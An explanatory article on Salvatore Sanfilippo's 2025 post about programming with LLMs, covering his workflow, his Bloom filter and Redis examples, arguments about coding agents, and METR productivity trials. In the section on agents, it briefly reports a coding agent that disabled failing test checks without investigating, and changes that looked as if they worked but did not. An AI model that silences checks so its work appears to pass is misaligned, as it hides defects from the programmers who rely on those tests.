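# Salvatore Sanfilippo's "Coding with LLMs in the summer of 2025 (an update)"

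## The post and how his view had changed since January 2024

The Italian programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes online as antirez, published the short blog post "Coding with LLMs in the summer of 2025 (an update)" on 20 July 2025. The post describes how he programs with large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text and code that produce text and code in reply to a prompt. He also recommends habits to other programmers and advises them to avoid certain tools for now.

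In 2009, Sanfilippo created Redis, a database that is fast because it keeps its data in memory. He led the project until 30 June 2020, when Gottlieb and Agra (2020) announced in *New Governance for Redis* that they were taking over. In his farewell, he explained that he had never wanted to be a maintainer and that he wrote code first of all to make something beautiful. Trollope (2024), the chief executive of the Redis company, reported in *Welcome back to Redis, antirez* that Sanfilippo had returned in December 2024 as an "evangelist" for the company. He was soon writing code again, mainly for vector sets, a Redis data type for similarity search.

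The July 2025 post is about frontier models, the most capable LLMs available at a given time, which for Sanfilippo then meant Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. He used them to catch bugs before the code reached users, write throwaway code to test ideas, debate designs, write parts of a program to his specification, and work with technologies just outside his expertise. He advised filling the context window (the text an LLM can take into account when it replies) with as much relevant material as possible, including code, documents and a "brain dump", his term for writing out everything the programmer knows about the task. He advised against retrieval (RAG), in which software selects fragments of a code base and shows the LLM only those. He also advised against most vibe coding, in which an LLM produces software from a general description and the programmer takes no part in how it is built.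 He recommended against coding agents, which are LLMs that use tools in a loop to read files, edit code and run commands by themselves. Instead, he wanted programmers to read every piece of code and move it into the program themselves. He expected his advice on agents to become outdated, and promised to be "the first to switch" when they became good enough.

### A savant for throwaway scripts

The post updates "LLMs and programming in the first days of 2024", in which Sanfilippo described about a year of work with ChatGPT and with smaller models on his own laptop. He compared LLMs to "stupid savants" because their reasoning was rudimentary and they invented facts, but they knew something about nearly everything. He thought such broad knowledge would have been of little use to programmers thirty years earlier, when they needed to know only a couple of languages, the classic algorithms and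 perhaps ten libraries. By 2024 programmers had to work with so many frameworks and interfaces that he considered even an idiot who knew them all useful.

Most of his successes were of this kind. He had learned machine learning with the Keras library and wanted to switch to PyTorch without reading its manual from start to finish. Since he already knew what network he wanted, he could ask GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for the PyTorch code and check the result. He also needed a small Bluetooth program for the Mac, which meant returning to Objective-C after ten years away. ChatGPT wrote little of the final code but explained why his attempts failed. He wrote that he could have managed without it but would not have tried, because the program was too minor to justify the effort. Measuring how much faster he worked would not capture this benefit.

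He let the model write a whole program only when the program was more or less disposable. GPT-4 took thirty seconds to produce a Python script that plots the learning curves of several experiments. Another script, which calculated average nightly prices from the booking records of his rental apartments, ran correctly on the first try. He could quickly check the output of both, and he asked LLMs only for things he could verify.

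### The Bloom filter test

Sanfilippo is an expert in system programming, the low-level work that databases require. When he did this work in C, however, he used LLMs as little more than convenient documentation. To show why, he included a test that any reader can check.

He asked GPT-4 for a small, good-quality C implementation of a Bloom filter, a compact structure that records which items belong to a set without storing them. The filter starts as a row of *m* bits, all 0. To add an item, the program uses *k* hash functions to compute positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To look an item up, it computes the same *k* positions and checks their bits. If any bit is 0, the item is not in the set. If all are 1, the item is probably in the set, but the result may be a false positive because adding other items could have set those same bits.

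Sanfilippo's prompt specified 100,000 strings and a false-positive probability of at most 5%, and it told the model to concentrate on the hashing. The mathematics is standard, and Walther, Mansour and Werner (2025), in *Extending the Applicability of Bloom Filters by Relaxing their Parameter Constraints*, set it out. After *n* insertions a given bit is still 0 with probability of about e^(−kn/m). A false positive needs *k* bits that are all 1, so its probability is

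(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

Adding hash functions makes each lookup check more bits, but it also fills the row faster. The best compromise leaves half the bits at 0, which happens when k = (m/n) ln 2. The size needed for a target probability *p* is then m = −n ln p / (ln 2)². For Sanfilippo's figures this gives about 623,500 bits, or 78 kilobytes, and k = 4.32. The number of functions must be whole, so a programmer has to round. Four functions give 5.03% and five give 5.10% (our calculation), so both slightly exceed the limit. The formula for *BF.RESERVE*, the Redis command that creates a Bloom filter, rounds up.

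GPT-4's program used the right formulas to compute the correct size and the number of hash functions, which it rounded down to 4, but it never used that number. The code contained only two hash functions, set two bits for each string, and included a comment suggesting that the reader add more functions if needed. With two functions and ideal hashing, about 27% of the bits end up set to 1, so the false-positive rate is 0.274², or about 7.5% (our calculation). This is 1.5 times the rate the prompt allowed. The program would have compiled and passed a casual trial, since its built-in test only added one string and looked it up.

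Sanfilippo objected more to the design of GPT-4's code than to its arithmetic. He thought a good programmer would see that the filter needs one hash function that can produce any number of unrelated results from the same string. GPT-4 had instead written two similar functions, as a poor tutorial might. When he asked explicitly for a function with *N* decorrelated outputs, the model wrote one that took an extra number and added it in at every character. He found this "significantly more acceptable".

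It is less of an improvement than it looks. The function only multiplies and adds, so changing the extra number shifts the hashes of all strings of the same length by the same amount. Two such strings that share one bit will therefore often share the others too (again our calculation). Sanfilippo spotted essentially this weakness in the answer from Mixtral, a smaller open model, whose function added the number only once, at the end. He then showed that function to deepseek-coder, a model running on his laptop, and told it that the results were badly distributed. The model identified the late addition as the cause and proposed a better mix. He still saw some use for LLMs in C, because they could find a fault when he pointed them towards it, but he could not trust them to produce a sound design unprompted.

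His second example came from his work on a library for files that store compressed LLMs, for which he needed to understand a format named Q6_K. It stores each weight of the network as a 6-bit number, with the lower four bits in one array and the upper two in another. Scale factors turn these small integers back into fractions. He gave GPT-4 the C declaration of the format and the function that decodes it, both of which fitted easily into the context window. GPT-4's explanation was useless, and when he asked for a simpler decoding function instead, it got the indexes and the treatment of negative numbers wrong. He ended up working the format out with pen and paper.

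He bet that LLMs would be able to do this within months, without a breakthrough, "just with a bit of scaling". He did not report rerunning the test, so we can't tell from his blog when he was proved right. But both results describe GPT-4 around the end of 2023 and are now out of date. In May 2026 Sanfilippo credited GPT 5.5 with making it possible to build, in one week, an engine that runs a large LLM from weights compressed to 2 and 8 bits. Two months later he expected the newest models to find far more errors in his changes to Redis than his own review would.

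### What changed in eighteen months

Sanfilippo's clearest reversal was on working alongside the model. In January 2024 he wrote that pair programming with an LLM "would be terrible", because the programmer would spend the whole time fighting off its nonsensical ideas. He added that he dislikes pair programming with people too. In July 2025 "pair-design" was one of his five main uses. He still expected some stupid proposals, but he now expected some very bright ones too, and he saw telling them apart as the human's job.

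Sanfilippo's view changed gradually. When he announced his return to Redis in December 2024, he called Claude his "reasoning / editor / coding partner". He had just asked it for a benchmark to measure how much faster a calculation on vectors would run with 8-bit numbers, and two minutes later he was testing the code. The benchmark was still the kind of disposable program the earlier post discussed, but it now helped him make a decision about the core of a database.

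A post from late May 2025 describes this collaboration in more detail, and the LLM's contribution was unimpressive. Sanfilippo was fixing a bug in vector sets, which store their items as a graph of links between neighbours. Every link should run both ways, but a corrupted file could contain a one-way link, which might cause the program to read memory it had already released. Checking each link in the obvious way raised the loading time for 20 million vectors from 45 seconds to about 90. He asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a faster method, and its best suggestion was to sort the links so that each search would be shorter.

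Sanfilippo came up with a better idea, which was to combine all the links into one running value with XOR, an operation in which anything that occurs twice cancels out. If every link has its partner, the value ends at zero. Gemini's reply raised the objection that memory addresses resemble one another, so several broken links might cancel by accident. He addressed this by hashing each link together with a secret random number before combining it, which Gemini's analysis found much safer. Sanfilippo took the episode as proof that human creativity was still ahead, and titled the post "Human coders are still better than LLMs". He also acknowledged that he might not have reached the idea without a "smart duck" to talk to, a reference to programmers' habit of explaining bugs aloud to a rubber duck. In 2025 Gemini had found a real flaw in a new algorithm for C code, whereas in 2024 GPT-4 could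 not reliably explain C code it was given.

Sanfilippo also reversed his ranking of languages. In 2024 he found that LLMs did well in Python and badly in C. In 2025 he complained that they fill Python code with unnecessary dependencies, and found their C "much better". This is weaker evidence than the Bloom filter, because he made the remark in passing and without code. It also partly reflects his taste, since he is a minimalist and C offers fewer libraries to add. But he was drawing on months of daily work on vector sets, during which Gemini and Claude had found bugs in his own C.

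Sanfilippo credits most of the improvement to the models, writing that their progress had "completely changed the game". But he had also changed how he prompted them. The Bloom filter prompt was a few sentences long and didn't mention the trap he knew was there. By 2025 he was telling programmers to warn the model about bad solutions that look good, and to sketch promising ones even when half-formed. GPT-4 and deepseek-coder had both done better in 2024 once he gave them a hint of that sort. In the Q6_K failure, however, GPT-4 had all the code it needed and still got the answer wrong. More context would not have helped it, so the 2025 method depended on models that could use that context.

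Much else in the two posts is the same. Sanfilippo still let an LLM write all of a small throwaway program but not all of a serious one. He still valued LLMs most at the edge of his knowledge. His example in 2024 was Objective-C, and in 2025 he suggested trying assembly language for an Amiga. Both times he warned that refusing to use LLMs puts people at a disadvantage. In 2024 he argued that asking the right questions is a skill, and that people who do not practise it will gain less from AI later. In 2025 he wrote that programmers who avoid LLMs for "ideological or psychological" reasons keep falling further behind.

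He was also consistent about who would benefit. In the first post, he feared that LLMs would at first help only those who already had an advantage, and observed that many capable programmers communicate very poorly. In the second, he claims that humans with LLMs outperform humans alone, but with what he calls a big "if": the humans must be able to describe a problem clearly and have experience with the models. Near the end of the January 2024 post, he had recommended clear communication as general advice for talking to colleagues as well as machines, and eighteen months later he had turned that advice into a working procedure.

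## The method: full context, two models and code moved by hand

In Sanfilippo's method, programmers give the model their knowledge of the program, its history and its purpose, and then judge the results. A frontier model's training covers more algorithms, libraries and papers than any programmer has read about, but the model has no information about a particular program except what someone puts in the context window. Sanfilippo called LLMs "good amplifiers and bad one-man-band workers". He wrote that when they work alone on anything substantial, they produce fragile code that is larger than necessary and full of local minima, which are designs that look better than close variants but are worse than a very different design.

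### Five uses

The first use is removing bugs before release. Sanfilippo believed he would eventually have found all the bugs that Gemini and Claude caught in vector sets, so the models saved time and kept the bugs from reaching users. In the Hacker News discussion of the post, a commenter called jacobr1 described a team that has an LLM review every proposed change. Simply asking for a review did not work, but the LLM's comments became useful once the team included its own guidelines in the request.

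The second use is throwaway prototypes, such as the benchmark he had Claude write in December 2024. The quality of such code hardly matters, because it won't become part of the program.

The third use is pair-design, in which the human contributes instinct, experience and taste, and the model contributes what the post calls "PhD-level knowledge". One reader objected that a doctorate mainly teaches people to do research. Sanfilippo agreed and said he meant expert-level knowledge without the other things experts can do. He added that an LLM doesn't code as well as a top programmer but can write a non-trivial program from the first character to the last without going back.

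The fourth use of LLMs is writing parts of a program to a clear specification. Sanfilippo uses the time this saves to develop more or better software.

The fifth is work with technologies next to one's expertise, and it drew the most serious objection. A commenter, entropyneur, said that LLMs gave him poor results outside his expertise, and that he only recognised this months later, when he had learned more. He gained most by delegating dull work he already knew well. Sanfilippo partly allows for this by recommending only technologies "contiguous with what you can do". A C programmer, for example, can follow most assembly language and run it to see whether it works. But a program that runs may still be badly designed, and newcomers to the technology are the least likely to notice.

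### Filling the context window

The first step is to paste in the relevant papers and large parts of the code base, or all of it if the model can handle that much. A single function doesn't show how the rest of the program uses it. When a reader asked how a code base designed for LLMs would look, Sanfilippo answered that it would look like one designed for people, with separate files for separate parts, good interfaces and sensible boundaries. This structure also lets a programmer paste one whole part and leave out the rest.

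The brain dump, which comes next, should warn against tempting bad solutions and explain why they are inferior, since a model is likely to offer them first. It should include half-formed good ideas, because LLMs can often work out the rest. It should also state the goals, the code style and the invariants (conditions that must always hold).

Vector sets show why a programmer has to state invariants explicitly. They use a graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). Sanfilippo explained in a later post that many HNSW programs allow one-way links. If a new item's best neighbour already has its full number of links, the program links the new item to the neighbour but adds no link back. This makes an item hard to delete, because the program can't find all the links that point to it. Sanfilippo wanted to free the memory of deleted items immediately, so he made every link run both ways.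 A model that had learned from the usual code could easily break this rule if it had no note about it.

For anything new or obscure, he also pastes in the documentation. Vector sets first shipped in Redis 8 in May 2025, as the programmer Simon Willison notes in *Scaling HNSWs*, and the models Sanfilippo was using did not know about them. When he wanted tests for vector sets, he added their *README.md*, the introductory file that comes with the code. It documents commands such as VSIM, which finds similar items, and settings such as M, which limits the links per item. Sanfilippo wrote that with this file in the context window, the LLM could use vector sets "at expert level immediately". Other programmers can check this advice on their own projects, since a test that calls a non-existent command fails as soon as it runs.

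### Two models and a clipboard

Sanfilippo warned that the most famous LLMs were not the best for coding. He preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro for finding complex bugs and reasoning about hard problems. He found Claude Opus 4 sometimes better at writing new code and its interface more pleasant, but recommended Gemini to anyone who could have only one. For complex problems, he wanted to go back and forth between at least two models to widen his view of the possible designs. A programmer who asks only one model may settle on its first reasonable proposal without considering others.

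His ranking was a personal judgement, and several readers disagreed with it. They used Opus or Gemini to plan and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 to write the code. Sanfilippo replied that this was "totally possible", because a model weaker on paper can do better in a particular field. He also thought Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, though stronger at their best, were in some ways less consistent than a 2024 version of Sonnet.

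He then moves code between the program and the models by hand. He told readers that he keeps the text editor vim on one side of the screen and the model's official web page on the other, and copies code with the Mac command *pbcopy*. He distrusts tools that stand between him and the model, because they may serve a slightly different version of it or show it only fragments of the code. Pasting everything himself lets him know exactly what the model can see. Price also mattered, since he found it very hard to use up the queries in Gemini's $20 subscription.

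Moving code by hand is meant to keep unread code out of the program. Sanfilippo calls this staying in the loop, and expects programmers who do it to keep a strong understanding of all their code. Copying and pasting can't guarantee that, since anyone can paste 300 lines without reading them. But the programmer does have to decide where the code goes, and that is a natural time to read it.

In a note published the day after Sanfilippo's post, also titled *Coding with LLMs in the summer of 2025 (an update)*, Willison (2025) shared Sanfilippo's preference for pasting exactly what the model needs into the web page. Some readers liked choosing what the model sees but not copying each file by hand. One sends chosen files to the model from the command line. Another had Claude write an editor plug-in that joins the files he selects into a single document, ready to copy.

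### The search for one-way links

Sanfilippo's most detailed example of pair-design is his May 2025 search for one-way links. Vector sets save their graph to disk with all its links because rebuilding it from the vectors would take about 100 times as long. A corrupted file can therefore bring one-way links into memory. These links are harmful because if A links to B but B doesn't link back, A still points to B's memory after Redis deletes B.

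For each link from A to B, the obvious check scans B's links for one back to A. With the default settings, an item can have 32 links on the graph's lowest level, so the program may need 32 × 32 = 1,024 comparisons per item, or about 20 billion for 20 million items (our calculation). The check raised the loading time from 45 seconds to about 90.

Gemini suggested sorting the links to allow binary search, a technique Sanfilippo already knew. Binary search halves the remaining list at every step, so it needs about five steps where a scan may need 32. He doubted that it would help with such short lists. The proposal was a typical local minimum, since it improved the scan without addressing whether the program needed to scan at all.

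Sanfilippo suggested a hash table, which can find an entry without searching through the others. The program would build a key from the two items and the level of the link, always putting the items in the same order so that links from A to B and from B to A had the same key. It would store the key when it first found a link and remove it the second time. Any key left at the end would belong to a one-way link. Gemini's reply was favorable but included a concern about the time needed to write each key as text and hash it. Sanfilippo answered that the program could copy the raw memory addresses instead.

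He then realised that he didn't need the table. The program could combine all the keys into one register with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Two copies of a key therefore cancel out, even if other keys come between them. The table below shows this with 4-bit keys and a register that starts at 0000.

| Step | Sound graph: key read | Register | Corrupted graph: key read | Register |
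|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 2 | 0101 | 0110 | 0101 | 0110 |
| 3 | 0011 | 0101 | 0110 | 0000 |
| 4 | 0101 | 0000 | | |

In the sound graph, the program processes each link twice, so the register returns to zero. If the link in step 4 were missing, the register would stay at 0101 and reveal the fault. The corrupted graph has three one-way links, but the third key happens to equal the XOR of the first two, so the register still ends at zero and the program accepts the damaged file.

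Sanfilippo had suspected that such collisions were possible and asked Gemini to assess them. Gemini's objection about similar memory addresses applied here, because three stray links are more likely to cancel when their addresses differ in only a few bits. He added that an attacker might guess the addresses. Gemini produced no great ideas when he asked for a remedy. His own was the hash with a secret random seed. It used a fast function called murmur-128, and the program would XOR its 128-bit outputs in place of the keys, so that similar addresses produce unrelated numbers. If the hash behaves randomly, a given set of broken links cancels with a probability of about 1 in 2^128 (our calculation), compared with 1 in 16 for random 4-bit numbers.

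Sanfilippo had not yet decided whether to use the scheme when he wrote the post, but it later went into Redis. In *mixer.h*, a source file in Redis 8.0.4, he replaces murmur-128 with a purpose-built mixing function but keeps the secret random numbers and the fixed order of the two items. In a later post, he calls the check "basically free" but gives no new loading time.

Sanfilippo therefore came up with every design that moved the work forward: the hash table, the XOR register and the seeded hash. Gemini contributed the sorted links, the objection about the overhead of the keys, a precise account of how the register could fail, and a review of the final version. This fits his description of pair-design, in which the human gets the pair out of a local minimum. But it is an anecdote about a single conversation with one model, and he says he opened that conversation with a bare question. He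 did not test whether Gemini would have found the XOR method if he had begun with the kind of brain dump he recommended two months later.

### When more context hurts

A reader of the July post objected that a larger context sometimes makes results worse. Sanfilippo replied that both too little context and "context flooding" hurt performance, and that "balancing is an art". The post had already made an exception for code bases so large that they would impair the model.

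Some code bases are too large for an LLM's context window. *RepoReasoner* (2026) gives Gemini 2.5's limit as up to 1 million tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process. Debian lists 217,142 lines of C in Redis 8.0.4. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is more than 2 million tokens, so Sanfilippo could not have fit all of Redis into Gemini's context window.

Performance falls well before the window is full. In *LongCodeBench*, Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues (2025) used real GitHub issues to test how well models answer questions about code and repair bugs. Long contexts were a weakness for every model they tested, including Google's flagship Gemini. As the input grew, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 29% to 3% and Qwen2.5's from 70.2% to 40%.

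Extra code in the context can hurt a model's performance even when the model finds the relevant lines. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, at lengths well within what their makers advertise. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence was immediately before the question. As a simple remedy, the paper proposes having the model recite the evidence it has found before it solves the problem, so that it can work from a short text.

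These results count against the advice to paste in the whole code base whenever possible. They also suggest that a good brain dump can't fully make up for including too much code, since placing the important facts next to the question did not prevent the loss. They count much less against the rest of the method, because the brain dump and the README are short and consist mostly of things the model needs and can't find elsewhere. Sanfilippo also writes of models grasping "thousands of lines of code", and 5,000 lines come to perhaps 50,000 tokens. That is near the lower end of the range in LongCodeBench's question-answering test, which *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) gives as 32,000 to 1 million tokens.

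Newer models still have this problem. *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on managing the context of coding agents, lists unnecessary, duplicate and stale material as harmful even when everything fits in the window. For programmers who paste by hand, old versions of a file earlier in the conversation are an obvious source of stale material. One commenter on Sanfilippo's post deals with this by gathering as much context as he reasonably can when discussing architecture, cutting it to the minimum when the model is writing code, and starting a new conversation with a different selection of files when the model gets stuck.

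## Why he advised against agents, and the two positions he rejected

Sanfilippo advised programmers not to use agents for three reasons. He thought that LLMs left alone write fragile, oversized code and fail completely on tasks above a certain complexity. He believed that retrieval "destroys LLMs performance" because the model sees only part of the code. He also thought that programmers who hand work over stop following it and lose their understanding of the program.

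Better models could solve the problem of bad code, and better tools could solve that of hidden code, but programmers still wouldn't understand code they hadn't read, however good it was. Sanfilippo apparently didn't consider that a sufficient reason by itself to avoid agents. He expected that AI working alone would eventually do many coding tasks better, and wrote that he would then keep coding by himself "just for passion".

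Sanfilippo limited his advice against agents to "right now" and exempted tests and utilities of a few hundred lines. He also told readers to try agents from time to time. In 2026 he wrote that the best models could finish medium-sized projects "almost unassisted".

In July 2025 he still sometimes used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal. He wrote on Hacker News that he had used it to write a Telegram bot that alerted him to interesting Commodore 64 listings. The bot worked after a few iterations. When he looked at the code he "wanted to puke", but he didn't mind, because he already knew how to write such a bot and would have learned nothing by doing it himself.

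Other commenters had similar trouble with more serious work. skippyboxedhero gave Claude 10 to 20 tasks through GitHub. It mostly managed the small ones, but its medium-sized changes usually looked as if they worked and didn't. ghm2180 found that Claude Code had disabled a set of failing test checks without investigating the cause, which was a serious bug.

### What the agents could see

Sanfilippo's objection to retrieval applies only to agents that use it. A typical retrieval system cuts the code base into fragments, converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in a vector database. When a request comes in, the system gives the model the fragments whose numbers are most similar to the request's. If an important function looks unrelated to the request, the system may leave it out.

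Claude Code had already abandoned this design. vadim-blog's *Agentic search* quotes Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, as writing that early versions used retrieval with a local vector database. In an exchange shown at the conference AI Engineer Europe 2026, Cherny said that agentic search had worked better. In agentic search, the model looks for code as it works, using one tool to find files by name, another called Grep to search their contents for text, and a third to open files.

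Cline, the maker of another coding agent, also chose not to index its users' code. Nine days before Sanfilippo's post, redskyluan (2025) pointed out in *Claude Code/Cursor is using grep?* that Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, did use vector search. The writer, a co-founder of a vector database company, thought Claude Code had made the worse choice because Grep "finds strings, not meaning".

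The objection therefore applied to Cursor but not to Claude Code, the agent Sanfilippo used. More broadly, he wanted programmers to control what the model sees, and agentic search doesn't give them that control. hamel.dev's *Is RAG dead?* describes agentic search as another form of retrieval, since software still selects the context. An agent that reads whole files can still fail to open the relevant one.

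A Hacker News commenter, libraryofbabel, thought Claude Code already gave Sanfilippo what he wanted, because it reads whole files and can make edits and run tests. Another commenter, Implicated, disagreed, replying that agents try to use as little text as possible and that programmers with a hard problem do better to choose the context themselves.

Implicated had combined the two approaches to add vector sets to phpredis, an extension that connects PHP programs to Redis. Claude Code examined the code and listed the files the model would need. Implicated then loaded them into a separate conversation with Claude, which wrote nearly all of the update in one attempt. It mixed up some Redis commands and versions, but its own tests caught the mistakes. Implicated is not a C programmer and used the result only for local testing, so this is weak evidence about production code. But it shows that a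 programmer can let an agent find the files and still decide what goes into the model's context.

### The case for delegating

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, had moved in the opposite direction. In early June, Ronacher (2025) wrote in *AI Changes Everything* that he was using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off". He didn't think he programmed any faster, but he felt he had gained "30% more time" in his day. He gave the agent instructions, read a book while it worked, and then reviewed its changes.

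Ronacher worked more like Sanfilippo than "hands-off" suggests, because he still read the code. In *A Year Of Vibes*, Ronacher (2025) wrote in December that he continued to "review a lot" and had not managed to "give in to the machine". He knew people who had stopped reviewing and were quite successful, and he didn't know what to make of them. The unreviewed code that others sent to open-source projects made him angry. The main difference from Sanfilippo was that Ronacher read the code after the agent had changed the program.

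On Hacker News, lmeyerov described delegating on a larger scale, running two or three copies of Claude Code at once and checking on them every 5 to 15 minutes. The commenter was happy to spend half as much of their own time on a task even if it took four times as long to finish.

Suppose a task takes a programmer one hour of full attention. On these figures, an agent would take four hours and need half an hour of the programmer's time. In those four hours, three agents would complete three tasks, while a programmer working without them would complete four. But the three tasks would take only an hour and a half of the programmer's attention, leaving two and a half hours for other work (our calculation). The factor of four is the slowdown lmeyerov would accept, not a measurement. If agents take less than three times as long as the programmer, three of them would also finish more tasks than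 the programmer would alone.

The commenter estimated that about half of professional programming suits this approach. Their team deliberately keeps its code conventional and uses agents to write compilers and GPU code, which the commenter considered similar to Sanfilippo's database work. But the team had recently solved a difficult timing bug by carefully selecting logs and code and pasting them into a web chat, much as Sanfilippo recommends.

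Other readers described ways to keep the control Sanfilippo wanted without copying and pasting by hand. Some, including dcre, preferred command-line tools, and afro88 noted that Cursor has a manual mode in which the programmer chooses all the context and no agent runs. These tools address most of Sanfilippo's reasons for copying by hand, but they are still intermediaries, which he distrusted, and they don't force the programmer to handle each piece of code.

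### The case for doing without

The commenter cratermoon asked why programmers who put so much effort into explaining a task should not just write the code themselves. Typing takes little time, and cratermoon considered a rigorous description of the problem to be "the essence of programming". On this view, a programmer who writes the brain dump has already done most of the work that the LLM is supposed to save.

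Another commenter, keeda, replied that a solution in one's head is still far from finished code. Given a short description, the model produces the data structures, database queries and tests, and sometimes handles cases the programmer hadn't considered. The programmer can also reuse much of the description, as Sanfilippo did with the README for vector sets. Cratermoon's argument is therefore strongest for a single change to code the programmer knows well. Sanfilippo partly accepted it, since he wrote that "there are times where you just are better alone".

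Dakiol objected that programmers were coming to depend on paid models for work they had always been able to do with free tools. Others answered that programmers had long paid for compilers and editors. Dakiol replied that anyone can switch from a paid editor to a free one, but giving up the best LLMs means accepting worse results, and doubted that Sanfilippo would give up Gemini and Claude for the open model Llama.

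"It's not that bad", Sanfilippo answered. He thought two open Chinese models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, were as good as the frontier models of a year earlier. He expected more to follow, because LLMs are very expensive to train but fundamentally simple. But going back a year would have meant losing much of the recent progress he valued. Willison estimated that a pair of computers able to run Kimi K2 at home would cost about $20,000. Another commenter noted that several cloud companies offered the open models for $2 to $3 per million tokens of output, so users at least don't have to depend on one supplier.

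A more hostile reader, bgwalter, suspected Sanfilippo of preparing the market for AI products from Redis. Sanfilippo replied that the post had nothing to do with Redis and was a follow-up to one he had written before rejoining the company.

In the post, Sanfilippo placed himself between agents and "ideological or psychological refusal" of LLMs, quoting the Latin saying "In medio stat virtus", or "virtue stands in the middle". His warning against refusal does not address cratermoon's concern about the cost of the work or dakiol's objection to needing the paid models, which dakiol accepted were better.

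### METR's trial

Another reader complained of being told that good experiences with LLMs were imaginary. In reply, cratermoon linked to a trial that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had published ten days before Sanfilippo's post. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. One developer worked on jsdom, described on domenic.me as an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

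The developers listed real tasks that they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow or forbid generative AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tools or none, and they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported the time they spent, including any corrections after review.

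The researchers measured the effect as

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI forbidden) − 1.

They estimated S at +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder. The researchers corrected for this using the developers' own estimates. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

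Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, including excessive optimism about AI and the size of the projects. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Developers reported that the AI lacked knowledge they had never written down, such as why an odd-looking line of code was still needed for older data. A brain dump is meant to supply this knowledge, though one developer said it was very hard to give the model. AI slowed the developers more on familiar kinds of task. One developer who was using Git hooks for the first time thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

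Some Hacker News readers dismissed the trial because Cursor was already outdated and fewer than half of the developers had used it before. Roywiggins replied that critics could say the same of any study, since the tools change faster than researchers can publish. Developers with Cursor experience were slowed about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is some evidence against Sanfilippo's belief that practice with LLMs gives programmers an advantage, although the researchers say much longer experience might help.

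Of the three positions, the trial supports only doing without AI, and only as a way to save time on familiar, mature code. This is awkward for Sanfilippo, because much of his Redis work is on such code, and he reported a clear speedup there without measuring it. But the trial did not compare his method with agents. The developers could use either, and in most of the tasks with AI they used Cursor's chat or agent. One of them, Quentin Anthony, worked rather like Sanfilippo. According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), he used Gemini to understand code and Claude to restructure it, and avoided editor plug-ins so that he could control what the model was given. The trial also did not test lmeyerov's approach of running several agents at once. The researchers warn that their result does not describe most developers or later models.

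METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither result rules out a slowdown, since both confidence intervals extend to a 9% increase in time. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks for the same reason. Those who worked on something else while an agent ran also had trouble saying how long a task had taken. The follow-up therefore weakens the case for abstaining, but it doesn't establish how much time agents save.

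### Where the positions part

Sanfilippo objected to designs that work but are worse than they should be, with flaws that tests seldom reveal. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of estimated work when they could use AI. This fits his complaint about oversized code, although Becker and colleagues judged the finished changes similar in quality with and without AI. They also had early evidence that agents working alone could often get the main function of a task right, but left out documentation and important tests. Ronacher relied on review to catch such faults, while cratermoon saw every extra line as a liability.

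People who delegate a task care more about how much of their own time it uses than about how long it takes. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that Claude Code made seven of METR's technical staff between 1.5 and 13 times faster on the tasks they gave it. It suggests that running several agents at once may have contributed. METR treats these figures as an upper limit, since people choose tasks that suit the agent and may not need all of the results. Sanfilippo's Commodore bot is a task of that kind.

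None of these studies measured how well programmers understood their code afterwards, so Sanfilippo's third reason rests on experience. The Hacker News commenter bGl2YW5j supported it, reporting that turning to the LLM too early led to disengagement, a poorer understanding of the code and frequent rewriting. But in METR's first trial, 75% of developers said they read every line the AI wrote, even though most of them were not copying it by hand from a web page.

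The second METR experiment gave some support to dakiol's worry about dependence. Developers turned down paid work on projects of their own choice because they would have had to do half of it without AI, and one compared working without it again to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. In a later survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence. People may be reluctant to give up the tools simply because they are useful, but a supplier could raise its prices whether or not that is the reason. Sanfilippo's method helps programmers keep the ability to work alone, but it left him as reliant on Google's and Anthropic's models as the people who delegated to agents.

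## His move to coding agents in 2026 and what he kept

In July 2025 Sanfilippo promised to switch to coding agents when they did "superb work", and he switched within six months. On 20 December 2025 he divided programmers into those who use LLMs as colleagues and those who use them as independent agents. He was still in the first group, and wrote that he interacted with LLMs only through the web pages of Gemini, Claude and others. On 11 January 2026, in "Don't fall into the anti-AI hype", he wrote that coding by hand was "no longer sensible" for most projects, except for pleasure.

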